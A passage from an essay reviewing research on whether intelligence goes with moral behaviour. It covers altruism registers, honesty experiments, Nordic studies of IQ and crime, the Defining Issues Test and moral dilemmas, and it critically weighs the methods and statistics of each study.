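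Voting and car ownership are doubtful measures of altruism for other reasons. People vote partly because they follow politics and enjoy taking part, and they may vote for policies that benefit themselves at others' expense. Elinder and Erixson claim only that these behaviours have prosocial elements. In the car measure, a household without a car counts the same as one with an ordinary petrol car, so an environmentalist who cycles instead of owning a car would be grouped with petrol-car owners.

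Donations to strangers are the best of the three measures. Donors who gave at least 2,000 kronor in a year could get a quarter of their money back in tax, but gifts did not cluster at that threshold, so the tax reduction doesn't seem to have been the main motive. Of the register results, the twin estimate for giving best supports a link between intelligence and generosity.

### Self-reported altruism and empathy

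In a survey, 581 of the men also rated their own altruism from 0 to 10. Men who scored one SD higher on the test rated themselves 0.15 SD more altruistic on average. This fits the idea that higher scorers care more about others, but Elinder and Erixson couldn't check whether the men who called themselves altruistic gave more, because their agreement with the respondents didn't allow them to link the answers to the registers.

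In a survey, Falk and colleagues (2018) found the same relation in many countries, but it was much weaker, at 0.04 SD. They asked people how good they were at mathematics instead of testing their intelligence, which Elinder and Erixson think may partly explain the weaker result. But Elinder and Erixson also asked the mathematics question in their own survey, and the answers predicted altruism at 0.11, so the question alone doesn't explain the 0.04 result.

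That 0.11 is also a little higher than expected. Self-rated mathematical ability correlated at only 0.40 with the test score, so if it were related to altruism only through tested intelligence, its correlation with altruism should have been about 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06. Perhaps people who rate themselves highly at mathematics also tend to rate themselves highly on altruism. With 581 men, the difference could easily be due to chance, but this possible bias is a reason for caution with any study that relies on self-ratings.

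Psychologists have used questionnaires to study why intelligent people might be more prosocial. In *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?* (2019), Guo and colleagues proposed empathy and moral identity as mediators, or intermediate steps. Moral identity is roughly how important being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. Tyshko (2020) reports in *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* that among 518 undergraduates, more intelligent students were more prosocial, and that the researchers attributed this to higher empathy and a more developed moral identity.

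Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, followed this up with 759 Chinese students. Scores on Raven's matrices correlated at 0.29 with self-reported altruism, which included things like listening to friends' complaints. The researchers also estimated how much of this correlation went through empathy. Students who scored one SD higher on intelligence averaged 0.30 SD higher on empathy, and among equally intelligent students, those one SD higher on empathy averaged 0.28 SD higher on altruism. Multiplying the two gives 0.084, or about 29% of the total correlation.

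This calculation assumes that intelligence affects empathy and that empathy affects altruism, but a survey at a single point in time can't establish either. The researchers also used only the total score from an empathy questionnaire that measured both sympathy for people in need and the ability to see things from their perspective. Sympathy is part of moral motivation, but taking someone's perspective is closer to moral competence, so we can't tell from the 29% whether the more intelligent students cared more or merely understood more.

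Guo and colleagues found that more intelligent students reported more altruism if they were low in mindfulness, the tendency to pay attention to the present moment, but less if they were high in it. The researchers had expected mindfulness to strengthen the relation between intelligence and altruism. They suggest that accepting things as they are makes people less inclined to act when others suffer. The reversal among mindful students was statistically weak, since the test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, not the "less than 0.001" stated in the paper. Other researchers would need to replicate such an unexpected result before it deserved much weight.

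### Lying when nobody can check

Honesty is easier to test without relying on self-reports. In a common experiment, people roll a die in private and earn more money for reporting a higher number. Researchers can't identify individual liars, but they can estimate how much lying there is in a group. Honest reports average 3.5. If a share q of the group always claims a six and the others tell the truth, the average will be 3.5 + 2.5q, so an average of 4.25 would suggest that 30% claim a six whatever they roll.

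If intelligence only helps people see which choice pays more, more intelligent people should lie more here, just as they should defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. *Clever enough to tell the truth* (Ruffle and Tobol, 2017) found the opposite. Self-interest explains this result less easily than it explains cooperation in a repeated game, so the result is stronger evidence that intelligent people are more moral. Their motive is still unclear, because they may be richer and care less about a small payment, or they may suspect that the experimenter can check.

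Small honesty experiments can easily miss a real difference because luck with the die adds a lot of noise. With 100 high scorers and 100 low scorers, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the share of liars only if it were nearly 30 percentage points.

Clever liars might also disguise their lies by claiming a five instead of a six. A group in which half the members always claim a five has the same average as one in which 30% always claim a six. The two groups would look equally honest if researchers compared only the averages, so researchers also need to check whether high scorers report suspiciously many fives.

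## Crime and law-abiding behaviour

The law requires everyone to refrain from assault and theft, while giving to charity and voting are optional. Court records therefore cover a more basic part of morality than tax records do, and they include people who would never take part in a psychology experiment. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime* reports that offenders' average IQ is 8 to 10 points lower than other people's, and that the correlation between IQ and criminal behaviour is about −0.20.

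### Violent convictions in Sweden

*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) examined 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. The men had taken an intelligence test when they enlisted for military service at about 18. The researchers checked whether each man was convicted of a violent offence between 1973 and 2009. These offences included assault, robbery, threats, kidnapping, arson and homicide, but not sexual offences.

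The test was scored from 1 to 9, with an average of 5, and each point corresponds to 7.5 IQ points. Men without a violent conviction averaged 5.2 and men with one averaged 3.8, a difference of about 10 IQ points. Frisell and colleagues write in their conclusion that the difference was more than one standard deviation, but it is about 0.7 by their figures.

The conviction rate fell at every step of the scale. Among men with a full brother in the study, 6.6% had a violent conviction, and the statistical model that the researchers fitted implies roughly these rates:

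| Test score | Approximate IQ | Share with a violent conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 21% |
| 3 | 85 | 11% |
| 5 | 100 | 6% |
| 7 | 115 | 2.5% |
| 9 | 130 | 1% |

The model slightly overestimates the rates at both ends, but the difference between the highest and lowest scores is still very large. Even at the lowest score, about four in five men had no violent conviction, so a low score poorly predicts what a particular man will do.

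### Comparing brothers

Poor or unstable homes might produce both low scores and violence. Frisell and colleagues estimated that each extra point on the test was associated with a drop of 0.19 standard deviations in a man's underlying tendency towards violent convictions. Adjusting for family income, growing up with a single mother and the size of the home town reduced the estimate only to 0.18. However, these are crude measures of a childhood, and none records how parents treated their children.

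The researchers therefore compared brothers with each other. Measurement error alone would shrink the estimates somewhat, so they also calculated the estimates they would expect if family background caused no confounding. The last column gives these values for a test reliability between 0.8 and 0.9.

| | Ordinary comparison | Between brothers | Expected without confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers who grew up apart | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16–0.17 |
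| Half-brothers who grew up together | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Full brothers | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.14–0.17 |

For full brothers, the estimate was 60–70% of the expected value, so confounding by factors that brothers share seems to account for 30–40% of the relation. If a man with an average score has a 6% chance of a violent conviction, the ordinary estimate implies a 2.5% chance for a man scoring 15 IQ points higher, and the estimate from full brothers implies a little under 4%.

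The estimate shrank most for brothers who shared the most of their upbringing. Frisell and colleagues suggest that parenting might explain this, including how much parents stimulate their children intellectually and whether they neglect or abuse them. But comparing full brothers leaves most genetic confounding in place, because they are about as similar in their genes as in their test scores, which correlated at 0.49.

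Two earlier sibling studies had found no significant relation within families, but one covered only 105 delinquents and their siblings, and the other only 411 thirteen-year-old twins. A much larger recent study, described in Örebro University's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods* (2025), supports Frisell and colleagues' finding. Oskarsson and colleagues followed nearly 500,000 Swedish men who had a parent with a criminal conviction. Men with higher ability were less likely to be convicted themselves, and most of this relation remained when the researchers compared brothers.

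A high resting heart rate also went with a lower risk of crime, but factors that brothers share explained most of that relation. Comparing brothers can therefore make an apparent protective factor largely disappear, but this did not happen with ability. Oskarsson and colleagues found the same patterns in the general population, which suggests that ability also matters for boys who aren't from troubled families.

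### Genes shared by fathers and sons

In *Paternal Antisocial Behavior and Sons' Cognitive Ability*, Latvala and colleagues compared the test scores of 1,177,173 Swedish men with their fathers' criminal records. Sons of fathers with any conviction scored 0.28 SD (about 4 IQ points) lower than other sons. If the father had a conviction for violence, the difference was 0.49 SD (about 7 points).

A criminal father might harm his son's development, for example by neglecting him or going to prison. Alternatively, father and son might share genes related to both crime and test scores. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared cousins whose fathers were half-siblings (who share about 25% of their genes), full siblings or identical twins. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Sons’ Intelligence Linked to Fathers’ Criminal History* explains, if a father's crimes directly lowered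 his son's score, the link should be equally strong in all three comparisons. Instead it weakened as the researchers accounted for more of the fathers' shared genes, and eventually disappeared.

So some of the genetic differences associated with convictions in fathers are also associated with lower test scores in sons. Such genes could also produce part of the correlation between intelligence and crime within a single generation. They might, for instance, make a person both more impulsive and worse at the test, without intelligence having any effect on crime. Or they might lower intelligence, which then makes crime more likely. Either would produce the pattern among the cousins, so we can't tell from the study whether intelligence itself affects crime. The study is, however, evidence against the idea that having a criminal father lowers a boy's score.

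### Finland and Norway

Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, used official records of Finnish men born in 1987 to test whether the relation exists only because a small group of men with very low ability commits many crimes. Across nine measures, offending fell mostly in a straight line as ability rose, with some bending at the extremes.

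*Dull minds and criminal acts* (Thompson, 2015) quotes the main comparison from a sample of 21,513, in which men in the three lowest of nine ability bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by the age of 21 as men in the three highest. Verbal ability didn't matter more than mathematical or spatial ability, which suggests the relation is with general intelligence.

Men in the lowest band offended slightly less than those in the next one up. Thompson suggests that some of them may live under carers' supervision and have fewer opportunities to offend. Among the highest scorers, the decline in offending levelled off and may have reversed slightly. Relatively few men score that high, and few of them offend, so this could easily be chance.

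*Initiation into crime* (Galloway and Pudney, 2011) studied Norwegians born between 1977 and 1981, using police charges instead of convictions. Between 22% and 25% of the men in each birth year had been charged at least once by the age of 23. At the peak age for a first charge, the risk of receiving one was 6 to 17 times higher for men in the lowest ability group than for men in the highest, depending on the type of crime.

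Galloway and Pudney adjusted for much more than Frisell and colleagues, including both parents' education and years of employment, divorce, the death of a parent and where the family lived. Some of these were strongly related to crime. Sons and daughters of highly educated fathers, for example, had an almost 60% lower risk of a first charge for violence than those whose fathers had only compulsory schooling. Yet adjusting for all of these factors only slightly weakened the relation between ability and crime.

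### Are clever offenders caught less often?

Intelligent offenders may simply be better at staying out of the police and court records that some studies rely on. Frisell and colleagues think this explains part of their result, since less able offenders may be easier to identify, more truthful and less skilful during interrogation.

Such a bias could be large. Frisell cites surveys in which Swedish victims said they had reported 34% of assaults to the police. Prosecutors take a suspect to court for about 20% of the violent crimes that victims report. Multiplying the two suggests that only about 7% of assaults lead to a prosecution.

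Galloway and Pudney set the problem out as a simple product:

recorded offending = actual offending × probability of detection.

The lowest and highest ability groups in Norway could be offending equally often only if the police were 6 to 17 times as likely to catch offenders from the lowest group. If the police were twice as likely to catch them, the lowest group would still be offending 3 to 8.5 times as often as the highest.

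Differences in the chance of detection also matter less for people who offend repeatedly. If one man has a 7% chance of being prosecuted for each assault and a more intelligent man has a 3.5% chance, the first is twice as likely to have been prosecuted after one assault. After 20 assaults, if the chances are independent, the probabilities are 77% and 51%, so he is only 1.5 times as likely. According to Frisell, a few per cent of the population commit about half of all crimes, and records probably identify these people fairly well whatever their ability.

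The most direct way to test whether clever offenders escape detection is to ask people what they have done. Galloway and Pudney describe a study in which Moffitt and Silva (1988) compared young offenders in New Zealand who were known to the authorities with undetected offenders who reported similar amounts of delinquency. The two groups did not differ significantly in IQ, but both had lower IQs than participants who were not delinquent. If clever offenders usually escaped detection, the undetected group should have had clearly higher scores. However, a non-significant result does not rule out a difference, and adult criminals may be better at avoiding detection than teenagers.

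Other researchers have also found a relation between low ability and self-reported offending, but surveys have gaps too. Näsi and colleagues, who compared trends in Finnish survey and police data, point out that surveys often focus on less serious offences and may miss some of the people in police registers. Some respondents also forget or conceal what they have done. Differences in detection between groups probably exaggerate the relation between ability and crime, but they would have to be implausibly large to account for all of it.

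### School, self-control and having more to lose

One proposed explanation is that children with low IQ scores struggle at school, lose interest or stop attending, and then drift into crime. In support of this, adjusting for school performance weakens the relation between IQ and delinquency. Frisell and colleagues recommend caution, because something else, such as a chaotic home, could cause both bad marks and crime, in which case the adjustment introduces bias. Children with low scores also have more conduct problems before they start school, so school failure may make things worse but can't be the whole explanation.

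Another explanation is impulsiveness. In *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the psychologist Stewart-Williams argues that intelligence improves self-control and helps people weigh long-term consequences against short-term gains. This fits the experiments at Warwick, where lower-scoring students more often gave up a larger later gain for a small immediate one. However, impulsiveness is about as heritable as intelligence and probably runs in families to a similar degree, so it could be a separate trait that happens to go with low scores. The comparisons of brothers would not reveal this.

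Intelligent people may also have more to lose. Galloway and Pudney built an economic model in which lower scorers offend more even though everyone makes equally good decisions. Suppose that a teenager is considering a theft worth r. With probability π, the police catch him and he pays a penalty P. He also expects to earn less as an adult. He loses an amount S because crime takes effort away from his education, and a further amount C if he gets a criminal record. In the simplest version, he cares only about his expected income and plans to live honestly as an adult. The theft then pays if

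r > πP + S + πC.

Galloway and Pudney assume that S and C are larger for more able people, because education raises their earnings more. As an invented example, suppose two teenagers are equally indifferent to the victim of a theft worth 1,000 kroner. Each faces a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of 2,000, and we ignore S. If a criminal record would cost the less able teenager 5,000 kroner in future earnings, his expected cost is 200 + 500 = 700, so the theft pays. If a record would cost the more able one 50,000, his expected cost is 200 + 5,000 = 5,200, so it doesn't.

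Galloway and Pudney consider the same result highly likely, but not certain, in a fuller version of the model where people are averse to risk and may continue offending as adults. The model also implies that if intelligent offenders are harder to catch, they have a reason to commit more crime because they are less likely to be punished. Their skill at avoiding detection would then reduce the real difference in offending while making the recorded difference larger than the real one.

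The model works best for crimes that people commit for money. A man who punches someone in a bar earns nothing by it and probably isn't thinking about his future wages. Yet in Norway the relation between ability and crime was at least as steep for violence as for most other crimes, so having more to lose is unlikely to be the only reason more able people commit fewer crimes. Self-control seems a more natural explanation for violence.

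### Legality and morality

Criminal codes prohibit some things that are not wrong and allow many that are. Galloway and Pudney's broadest category of crime ranges from breaking the speed limit in a boat to treason. Researchers who study "antisocial behaviour" often go beyond the law and include truancy or under-age drinking. Frisell mentions a 1936 study that classed one participant as delinquent for unrepentant homosexual behaviour. But a man can humiliate his wife, betray his friends and cheat his business partners without breaking the law. Some of the worst acts in history were legal under the governments that organised them.

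Some offences have much clearer victims than others, so comparing them can partly show whether more intelligent people avoid harming others or merely obey rules. In Norway, the relation between ability and offending was steepest for violence and the more serious thefts, and weakest for alcohol and drug offences. Greater obedience alone would not obviously explain this difference. The records therefore support the claim that higher scorers injure or rob other people less often.

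Crime registers don't show why people obey the law. A man might refrain from robbery because he cares about the victim, fears prison or has never needed the money, and the register would look the same in all three cases. Concern for others might also change what people do with their intelligence. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies suggesting that among people with psychopathic personalities, the more intelligent may be more prone to violence.

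### Very high IQs and white-collar crime

Few criminologists have studied offenders with very high IQs. For *Criminal Genius*, Oleson (2016) surveyed 465 people with an average IQ of 149 and a comparison group of 756 with an average of 115. The survey covered 72 offences, from abusing work privileges to homicide. Contrary to expectation, a larger share of the high-IQ group admitted offending, and that group reported more offences.

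The survey and the registers cover different ranges of IQ, which may explain why they seem to disagree. The survey's comparison group had an average IQ of 115, well above the population average, so the survey compares high scorers with very high scorers. The registers mostly contain people with scores between low and high. Both results would fit if crime fell as IQ rose to about 120 and then levelled off or increased slightly, although the survey is weak evidence for an increase.

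The main problem is how Oleson found the participants. The high-IQ group came from a society for the top 0.1% of scorers, from elite universities and from prisons in Britain and the United States. Including prisoners automatically raises the amount of crime in the group. The comparison group also completed the questionnaire seven years later than the high-IQ group. Oleson had to estimate some IQs from self-reported scores, education or occupation. The IQs go up to 190, which should occur about once in a billion people on the standard scale, so we can't take the highest scores at face value.

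Of all types of crime, we would most expect intelligent people to commit white-collar crime. On Oleson's trend line, the share of people who admitted at least one white-collar offence rises by about 3 percentage points with every 10 points of IQ, from just over half at an IQ of 100 to nearly 80% at 190. The offences include copying copyrighted material and forging a signature, as well as manipulating accounts and using privileged information to invest. Someone who once copied a music cassette counts as an offender, so the high percentages are not evidence that most intelligent people commit fraud.

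The Nordic studies can't fill this gap. Frisell and colleagues counted only violent crime, and Galloway and Pudney left out economic offences because there were too few for a detailed analysis. White-collar crime may be harder to detect than street robbery, so the objection that clever offenders are caught less often is more serious here.

People with higher scores also have more opportunity to commit some crimes. Almost anyone can hit someone or steal a bicycle, but embezzling from a pension fund requires a job with access to its money, and people with higher scores are more likely to get such jobs. Even if they committed more fraud overall, they might be more honest than other people would be in the same position. To find out, researchers would have to compare people with equal access to other people's money, such as accountants in the same firm.

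## Moral reasoning and moral judgement

Court records don't show how people decide what is right, so psychologists study this by presenting people with moral dilemmas and examining their reasons. More intelligent people should do somewhat better on these tests, but it is less clear whether the tests measure anything besides intelligence, or whether people who score well also behave better.

### Kohlberg's stages

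The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg shaped research on moral reasoning from the late 1950s. In his best-known dilemma, a woman is dying, and a pharmacist charges far more for a drug that might save her than it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can't raise the money, and the pharmacist won't lower the price or let him pay later. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug.

Kohlberg cared about people's reasons, not about whether they said yes or no. He sorted the reasons into three levels, each made up of two stages. Someone can argue for either answer at every level:

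| Level | A reason to steal | A reason not to steal |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | Heinz would be lonely without his wife | He would go to prison |
| Conventional | A good husband looks after his wife | Theft is illegal, and society depends on people obeying the law |
| Postconventional | Any fair system of rules would put a life before property | Property rules protect everyone, including others as desperate as Heinz, and he couldn't justify an exception to them |

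Kohlberg believed that people in all cultures go through these stages in the same order, without skipping any, and that the higher stages are morally better. His account of the highest stage drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own position in it.

Narvaez and Bock (2002) note that Kohlberg's interviews produced little evidence of thinking at stage 5 and virtually none at stage 6, the two highest stages. This may partly reflect the method, since interviewees had to come up with an argument and put it into words. Someone might sense that an unjust law deserves less respect without being able to explain why.

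### The Defining Issues Test

James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test (DIT) in the 1970s as an alternative to interviews. Participants only have to recognise good reasons, which is easier than producing them. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) reports that Kohlberg doubted the method until his death and teased its users that it reminded him of alchemy.

The original test has six dilemmas, including Heinz's, each followed by 12 short considerations. For Heinz's dilemma, these include whether the community's laws will be upheld, whether it is only natural for a loving husband to steal, and what values should govern how people treat each other. Participants say what Heinz should do, or that they can't decide, then rate the importance of every consideration and rank the top four.

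The traditional score, P, is the percentage of ranking points that go to postconventional considerations across all the dilemmas. In each dilemma, the consideration ranked first gets 4 points, and the next three get 3, 2 and 1. Someone who ranks postconventional considerations first and third gives them 6 of the 10 points for that dilemma. A newer score, N2, also takes account of how clearly a person's ratings separate the more advanced considerations from the less advanced ones. Neither score depends on what the person thinks Heinz should do.

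Rest and his colleagues also dropped Kohlberg's idea that people move through moral stages one at a time. In their view, everyone uses a mixture of three ways of thinking, based on personal interests, maintaining norms and postconventional ideals, and the proportions shift as people develop. They define postconventional thinking broadly, as basing moral duties on ideals that people can share and that remain open to criticism. This definition includes libertarian and conservative philosophers as well as liberals like Rawls, but excludes people who base morality on a divine will that humans may not question.

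A devout woman who spends her evenings feeding the homeless because God commands it could therefore get a low score. The test ranks ways of justifying moral claims, and the ranking is a philosophical position that many people would reject.

### Intelligence and moral reasoning scores

Fasko and Fair's *Intelligence and Moral Development* found strong claims about intelligence and morality in the early literature but rather weak studies. In 1941, Wiggam announced that science had shown that moral character rises with intelligence. Some of his evidence came from tests of character that he didn't identify. He also cited research by Hartshorne and May on more than 10,000 pupils aged 8 to 16, which measured conduct rather than reasoning and found that the more intelligent pupils were more honest.

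Shumsky (1956) looked at judgement more directly. Highly intelligent pupils did better than pupils of average intelligence on two of four aspects of judgement, one of which was understanding the meaning of rules. But on the same two aspects, older pupils of average intelligence did better than younger, highly intelligent ones. A few years' difference in age seems to have mattered more than the difference in intelligence.

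Many later researchers compared "gifted" children with others, and Fasko and Fair object that these researchers often equated giftedness with intelligence. A school might call a child gifted because of good marks, musical talent or a teacher's recommendation. A Spanish study of 44 children relied on an unspecified professional's judgement, not an intelligence test, to identify those with high ability. If such children reason better about morality, the cause could be intelligence, ambition, better schooling or some other quality that influenced the professional's judgement.

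Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2019) give the best summary of the DIT results in *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*. They pooled 18 studies with 6,992 participants and found a positive effect of 0.24 between academic ability and moral reasoning. The relation is modest, and academic ability is only a rough stand-in for IQ. Corcoran and colleagues also mention one study that found no significant relation with verbal ability and another in which scores on Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles used at Warwick, did not predict moral reasoning.

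Education predicts DIT scores much better. Rest and colleagues report that it accounts for 30–50% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.71. Their samples range from junior high school pupils to people with PhDs, so the correlation is higher than it would be among adults with more similar schooling. But in a dozen studies covering 755 college students, scores also rose by about 0.8 standard deviations between the first and final years. More intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, so part of their advantage on the test may come from what they learn or whom they meet there.

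Among young children, the relation may not exist. Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016) tested the intelligence of 129 German children aged six to eight with non-verbal puzzles, then showed them picture stories in which, for example, one child stole another's sweets. Intelligence was unrelated to the feelings that the children attributed to the characters and to the reasons they gave. A sample of this size has about a 40% chance of missing a true correlation of 0.20, so the study may have missed a modest relation. The stories may also have been too easy to understand for intelligence to help. The DIT, by contrast, requires the reading level of a 12-year-old, and its considerations are quite abstract.

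### The verbal-ability dispute

If intelligent people do better on a moral test only when it is hard to read, the test may be measuring reading ability. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) examined this possibility in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability*, which reports two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5% of intellectual ability. They scored higher on the Defining Issues Test (DIT) than both their peers of average ability and college freshmen four to five years older.

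Superior verbal ability appeared to explain their lead, and none of the other psychological variables that Sanders and colleagues examined did. The researchers concluded that they had not confirmed that the test measures something distinct from verbal ability. They went further in a passage that Corcoran and colleagues quote, calling the test "simply another way of measuring verbal ability".

Thoma, Rest and colleagues replied in 1999 with a review of more than 20 studies. They argued that DIT scores still predict political attitudes, professional decisions and other outcomes after researchers control for verbal ability or general intelligence.

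The strong version of the criticism, that the DIT measures only verbal ability plus random error, is hard to defend. If it were true, verbal ability would correlate more strongly with political attitudes than DIT scores do, because random error would weaken the DIT's correlations. Rest and colleagues report that DIT scores typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.65 with political attitudes, and it seems implausible that verbal ability is even more closely related to people's politics.

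Teaching can also raise DIT scores. In a review of more than 50 studies, programmes in which people discussed moral dilemmas raised scores by 0.41 standard deviations, while scores in comparison groups rose by 0.09. Discussing dilemmas is unlikely to improve general verbal ability that much, although participants might learn which kinds of reasons their teachers like.

Sanders and colleagues could still be right that verbal ability explains why gifted adolescents outscore others on the DIT, even if DIT scores also reflect something else. Similarly, age explains why ten-year-olds are taller than six-year-olds, even though children of the same age also differ in height.

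That something else might be politics. Emler and colleagues (1983) objected that Kohlberg's scheme presents political ideology as cognitive development. Rest and colleagues reply that height and weight are also correlated but are still different things. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the two are identical, but political outlook could still account for some of what the DIT predicts. Someone who ranks individual rights above established authority on the test will probably also favour stronger rights for people accused of crimes, because the two questions are so similar. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* lists an experimental index, calculated from the test, as a proxy for a "humanitarian liberal perspective".

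Corcoran and colleagues found only a very weak correlation between test scores and political orientation, −0.07 across 14 studies and 12,814 people. Perhaps scores are related much more closely to opinions on particular issues than to a general position on the left or right. If so, the high correlations that Rest and colleagues report are weaker evidence for the test, because the issues they mention, such as free speech and religion in schools, resemble the test's subject matter.

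The DIT therefore seems to measure more than vocabulary, but much of very intelligent people's advantage on it may be verbal. Whether the rest of their advantage reflects better moral reasoning depends on whether one agrees that postconventional reasons are better.

### From reasoning to conduct

Kohlberg expected people who reason better about moral questions to act better. In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action*, Blasi (1980) reviewed the early research and found considerable support for a link between moral reasoning and action, with the clearest evidence for delinquency and weaker evidence for honesty and altruism. He found little evidence that postconventional thinkers resisted social pressure better than others when they had to act.

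Rest and colleagues cite a review in which DIT scores were significantly related to 32 of 47 measures of prosocial behaviour and professional decision making. If there were no real relation, chance would produce only about two or three significant results. However, researchers may not have published all their null results, and a count of significant results doesn't measure how strong the relation is.

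In *How Can Prosocial Behavior Be Motivated*, Ding, Shao and colleagues (2018) gave 264 Chinese students a different test, which scores how consistently people judge arguments for and against a decision by the same moral standards. After telling the students that the study was over, the researchers asked whether they would help with another survey without pay, and for how long. Students with higher moral judgement scores offered more time, with a correlation of 0.27 among men and 0.29 among women. Offers correlated about as strongly with how moved students felt when they recalled someone's good deed (0.22 and 0.35). The researchers did not measure intelligence, so more intelligent students might have both scored higher and offered more time. Students may also have offered more time than they would have given.

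Even if these correlations are accurate, intelligence could not improve conduct much through better moral reasoning. Suppose intelligence correlated at 0.30 with moral reasoning, and moral reasoning at 0.30 with helping. If intelligence affected helping only through moral reasoning, intelligence and helping would correlate at just 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09.

The gap between delinquents and other young people is larger. *The Moral Judgment of Juvenile Delinquents* (Stams, Brugman and colleagues, 2006) pooled 50 studies and found that delinquents scored 0.76 standard deviations lower on moral judgement. At that gap, a randomly chosen non-delinquent would score higher than a randomly chosen delinquent about 70% of the time. Delinquents also tend to have lower IQs, but the gap remained after controlling for IQ.

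This still doesn't show that poor reasoning leads to crime. A teenager who steals may come to think that everyone just looks out for themselves, because that makes the stealing easier to live with. The gap was particularly large for young people in custody, where it may be sensible to adapt by thinking mainly about punishment and personal advantage.

Moral learning can also fail in people of normal intelligence. Fasko and Fair mention patients whose prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was damaged before the age of 16 months. These patients had normal language and intelligence, but they never properly learned moral rules, and they later shoplifted and behaved in sexually aggressive ways. Such cases are very rare and involve serious injuries, so they are weak evidence about ordinary differences between people.

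One reason for the modest link with everyday conduct may be that the DIT was not designed to cover most of it. Rest and colleagues distinguish "macromorality", which concerns laws, institutions and cooperation between strangers, from "micromorality", which concerns how people treat those around them. They consider Kohlberg's approach useful mainly for macromorality. A person could have sophisticated views on civil disobedience and still be rude to people and let down their friends.

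### Do professional ethicists behave better?

Philosophers who specialise in ethics spend their careers reasoning about right and wrong. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They asked about topics including voting, charitable giving, blood and organ donation, eating meat, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails. They also measured some of these behaviours directly, for instance by looking up voting records and sending professors emails that appeared to come from students.

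Ethicists held stricter views on some issues, but on no issue did they behave clearly better than both comparison groups. The difference was most striking for meat:

| | Considered regularly eating mammals morally bad | Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it the previous evening.

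In an earlier study, *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), Schwitzgebel checked which philosophy books were missing from leading academic libraries. Obscure contemporary ethics books, which mostly professors and advanced students would borrow, were about 50% more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. This is fairly weak evidence, because nobody knows who took the books or whether they meant to keep them.

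These comparisons suggest that extra practice in moral reasoning doesn't improve conduct much. They don't show whether intelligence does, because all the professors were highly educated and probably quite intelligent. Other professors may already reason well enough about ordinary duties, such as answering students' emails, that more expertise would add little. Some ethicists may also use their skill to justify what they already wanted to do.

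### Sacrificial dilemmas

Psychologists have also studied moral judgement with dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. The consequentialist answer, which looks only at outcomes, is to sacrifice the one. The deontological answer is to refuse, because some acts are wrong even if they lead to a better result. According to the influential dual-process model, people reject the sacrifice because of a quick emotional reaction and accept it after deliberation. If so, one might expect intelligent people to accept it more often.

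Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind*, tested whether people with higher cognitive ability make more consequentialist judgements, using three studies with 675 participants. Two groups of Belgian students solved timed logic problems, and a group of North Americans recruited online took a vocabulary test. The overall correlation between test scores and consequentialist judgement was −0.02. The researchers calculated a Bayes factor of 7.2, which means that the data were 7.2 times as probable under no relation as under the positive relation they had expected. Under other statistical assumptions, the factor ranged from 2.7, which is weak evidence, to 199.5.

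Some earlier researchers had found that people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test gave more consequentialist answers. The test consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, so success depends on willingness to stop and think as well as on ability. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that this willingness, rather than ability, explains the correlation, but they didn't measure it. The correlation may also be weak. It was 0.39 in the original sample of only 41 people, but 0.15, 0.08 and 0.00 in three larger samples.

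Even a strong relation would not have shown that intelligent people are more moral. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether it is right to kill one person to save five, and a psychologist can't settle the question by scoring one answer as correct.

People can also give the same answer for different reasons. One person may agree to the killing reluctantly, because five deaths are worse than one, while another may not mind killing. Bostyn and colleagues cite several studies in which people with more empathic concern were more likely to reject the sacrifice.

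To separate these reasons, one of their three studies paired dilemmas in which harm would prevent something worse with dilemmas in which it would not. For example, participants judged whether it was acceptable to torture someone to stop a bomb from exploding, and whether it was acceptable to torture someone to stop them vandalising a bus stop. A person's consequentialist score is the share of harms they reject in the second kind of dilemma minus the share they reject in the first. Someone who accepts the harm in every dilemma scores 0 − 0 = 0, although they would have looked like a consequentialist on the bomb question alone.

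A consequentialist answer also requires no sacrifice from the person who gives it, because the person who dies is always someone else. Giving away a large part of one's income to help strangers would be better evidence of concern for everyone's welfare. Psychologists call this more generous side of consequentialism impartial beneficence. Bostyn and colleagues acknowledge that it might be related to intelligence even though willingness to sacrifice others is not.

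## The moral values people say they hold

Dilemmas test how people apply their values, whereas values questionnaires measure what people say they consider important. Two studies that used these questionnaires seem to contradict each other. In Britain, people who did better on intelligence tests gave weaker support to every kind of moral concern, including compassion. In Australia, people who did better said they cared more about others' welfare.

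### British adults and Australian job applicants

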